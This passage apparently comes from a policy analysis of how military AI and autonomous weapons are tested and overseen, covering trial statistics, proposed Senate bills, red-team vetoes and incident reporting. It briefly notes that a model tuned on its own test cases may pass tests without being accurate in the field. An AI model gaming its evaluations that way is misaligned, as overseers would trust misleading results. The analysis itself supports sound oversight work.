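| Trials without an error | Error rate supported with 95% confidence | Wrong outputs still possible in 1,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below about 1% | Up to 10 a day |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | Up to 1 a day |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Up to 1 every ten days |

To support an error rate below 1%, testers need about 300 trials if no errors occur and about 475 if one does. They must also count every attempt at the test. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error, but that chance rises to 14% if the developer can run the whole test three times and report the best result.

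Good systems often fail such tests too. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Three hundred trials are too few to tell a good system from a mediocre one, but a commander who needs a system that failed may see the test as an obstacle.

The trials must also be independent. If testers take 300 pictures of 30 vehicles, and the model recognises each vehicle in either all of its pictures or none of them, they have in effect run only 30 trials. A perfect score then supports an error rate below about 10%, not 1%.

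Test results apply only to the conditions tested, even when the test is large and varied. Suppose a model errs in 20% of uses during dust storms and never at other times. If 5% of uses occur in dust storms, its overall error rate is 1%. If half do, the rate is 10%. Testers who work only in clear weather will find no errors, however many trials they run. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would address part of this problem by requiring tests in environments with a realistic civilian presence, as Just Security reports.

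The difficulty of running 30,000 trials depends on what the system does. Image software can process 30,000 saved pictures quickly, so the hard part is collecting enough different pictures with known answers. Developers cannot fire 30,000 missiles, so they rely on simulation, but a simulator leaves out any condition its designers did not think of. Testing a person and a program together is slow. At ten minutes per decision, 30,000 trials would take 5,000 hours.

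Strictly, the trial count starts again after every update, because the new version may behave differently. A program that changes every two weeks would need more than 2,100 trials a day to support an error rate below 1 in 10,000 before its next change. Developers can rerun old test cases to check that known errors have not returned. But if they use the same cases to improve the model, it may learn to pass the test without becoming more accurate in the field.

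Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of a human operator doing similar work. This standard is sensible because people err too, but testing against it also takes many trials. If the operator errs in 2% of cases and the system in 1%, testers need about 1,800 trials of each for an 80% chance of showing that the system is better.

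### Certificates, vetoes and incident reports

Because testing before use will miss some errors, several proposals add checks at other times. The earliest would require a company to earn a certificate before it wins a contract, when the Pentagon has the most influence. Once the Pentagon has paid for a system, it may field the system despite known faults, as the Army did with an early Patriot interface. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have introduced a bill built around certification and assurance, though it would not necessarily require a certificate that early.

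Before the contract, however, there may be only a prototype to test, and a small company may be unable to pay for thousands of trials. A certificate for a trained model also applies to only one version, so it would need an expiry date, or a rule that retraining suspends it until the company repeats the main tests.

A red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, can find errors that ordinary tests miss. Its findings matter more if they can keep the system from being fielded. Under the directive, the Pentagon's chief tester evaluates major weapons but is not one of the three officials who approve them. Operational tests showed before 2003 that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, and a veto over fielding would have forced the Army to respond.

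A red team with enough time will make almost any system fail, so giving it an unlimited veto could keep every system out of use. The Pentagon could limit the veto to failures that the team can reproduce under realistic conditions and that could lead to an attack on friendly forces or civilians. A senior official could still overrule the team, but would have to record the reason and tell the system's users about the fault.

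Incident reporting begins after a system is fielded, and it is the most useful of these measures for unexplained errors because people can report an error without knowing its cause. Just Security describes similar plans in both chambers' versions of the annual defence bill. The Senate version would create a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI, and the House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

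Pooling reports can reveal a shared fault that no single unit could recognise. Suppose each of 50 units averages one unexplained error every 100 days. If five units each see one on the same day, each will probably dismiss it as an ordinary glitch. But the 50 units together average only one every two days, and would see five or more on the same day by chance only about once in 16 years. An office that received all the reports that evening could warn every unit by the next morning.

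One model is the confidential system that NASA runs for American pilots to report mistakes. NASA removes identifying details and alerts others to hazards. People report more when they do not expect punishment. Armed forces would find this system harder to copy, because a report may reveal a weakness to an enemy, expose an officer to discipline or embarrass a contractor. A short first report could leave out the operation and names, and give only the software version, the conditions, the wrong output and any workaround. The Patriot office could have sent such a report before the Dhahran attack.

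Just Security notes that most of the Senate bills concentrate on technical failures, and few require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on software. At Barisha in 2019, Maven reportedly detected a real car, so a repository limited to technical failures might not have recorded the two deaths. The bills also do not limit the pace of operations or systematically require an assessment of the harm an AI system might do to civilians.

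The Senate version would go further than the House version by sorting military AI used in targeting into two risk tiers, training people to question and override the AI's outputs, and dropping the waiver in Slotkin's proposal. The House version would leave more detail to the Pentagon's update of the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, which may differ from both versions.

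### Smaller oversight offices and the September hearing

Applying new rules also takes staff. The directive makes the Pentagon's chief tester responsible for setting standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the tester's office to cut its staff by about half, saying some of its functions were redundant. Some redundancy is useful in testing because a second team may try conditions that the developer's testers left out. The armed services can still run their own tests, but they want the weapons, which gives them a reason to accept weak results.

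The administration has also tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine for reducing civilian deaths. To do so, it needs Congress to repeal the law that requires the center, according to an anonymous official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In the same article, an analyst named Deptula argues that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful in a war with an opponent such as China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. His concern is fair for checks made during a battle but weaker for fixed targets. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would protect another part of this work by requiring a civilian-harm office in the Pentagon's policy branch.

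Congress has had trouble finding out how the military uses AI. NOTUS found that even leaders of the House defence committee did not know how it was being used in the Iran war. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on accountability, civilian protection and human control, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Military Times reported that witnesses at the hearing questioned human approval as a safeguard.

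The commission is a House body that investigates human rights but does not write legislation. Its five listed witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. None represented the Pentagon or its software suppliers, so no witness could tell members how often Maven's recommendations had been wrong.
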